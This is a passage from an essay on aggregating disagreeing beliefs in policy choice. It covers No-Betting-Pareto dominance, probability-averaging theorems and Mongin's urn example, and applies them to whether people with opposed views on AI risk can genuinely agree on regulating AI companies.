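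Their alliance is fragile. If they talked about what licences would do and both moved to 50%, both would drop their support. If the law passed, at least one of them would learn from its effects that it had been a mistake, and would probably campaign to repeal it. Until then they would struggle to agree on any amendment, since any change that made the law more likely to slow development would please her and worry him.

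Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test for such cases. They point out that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be mistaken, so a trade between people with incompatible beliefs may only reflect somebody's mistake. They therefore require that everyone support the choice and that there be some single set of beliefs under which everyone would support it. The licensing law and the duel fail this test. The $10 billion precaution passes, because both forecasters would still support it if they shared a credence of 1%. So people with very different credences can genuinely agree on a policy.

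Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) set a stricter condition, requiring society to follow unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that, under this requirement, society's probabilities must be a weighted combination of its members' probabilities, and its values a weighted combination of their values. The plain average of the two forecasts, 12.6%, is one such combination, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

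Even agreement on a probability can be misleading. Mongin imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. Suppose 10% of the balls are white, and both people draw a white one. Someone asks each of them for the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Each knows that they drew one, so the number is even only if the other person did too, and both say 10%. An observer who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, which makes the probability 100%, but any weighted average of the two answers would be 10%. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls such cases "complementary ignorance" and notes that the 2004 condition doesn't exclude them. Similarly, if two AI experts both gave a catastrophe 10%, each because of a different private warning sign, their agreement on 10% could disappear once they told each other what they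 had seen.

Representing people's beliefs as ranges of probabilities doesn't remove these problems. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a variant of the Pareto principle conflicts with respecting people's tastes even if everyone starts from the same set of priors.

People with opposed beliefs about AI already support regulating it. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, calls for intervention because he thinks AI companies are running reckless experiments in pursuit of something imaginary. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doubts that AI systems act on motives of their own, but wants developers and governments to deal with the harm that people could do with them. The concerned forecaster wants intervention because she thinks the companies may succeed in building a superintelligence. All of them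 could support a rule that makes companies contain their experiments properly, and since that rule would be useful on any of their views, their agreement need not be spurious. The agreement would be hard to extend to a ban on more capable models. Newport would be content with companies that built useful products and followed ordinary safety procedures, whereas the concerned forecaster might regard a well-run company with a more capable model as the greatest danger.
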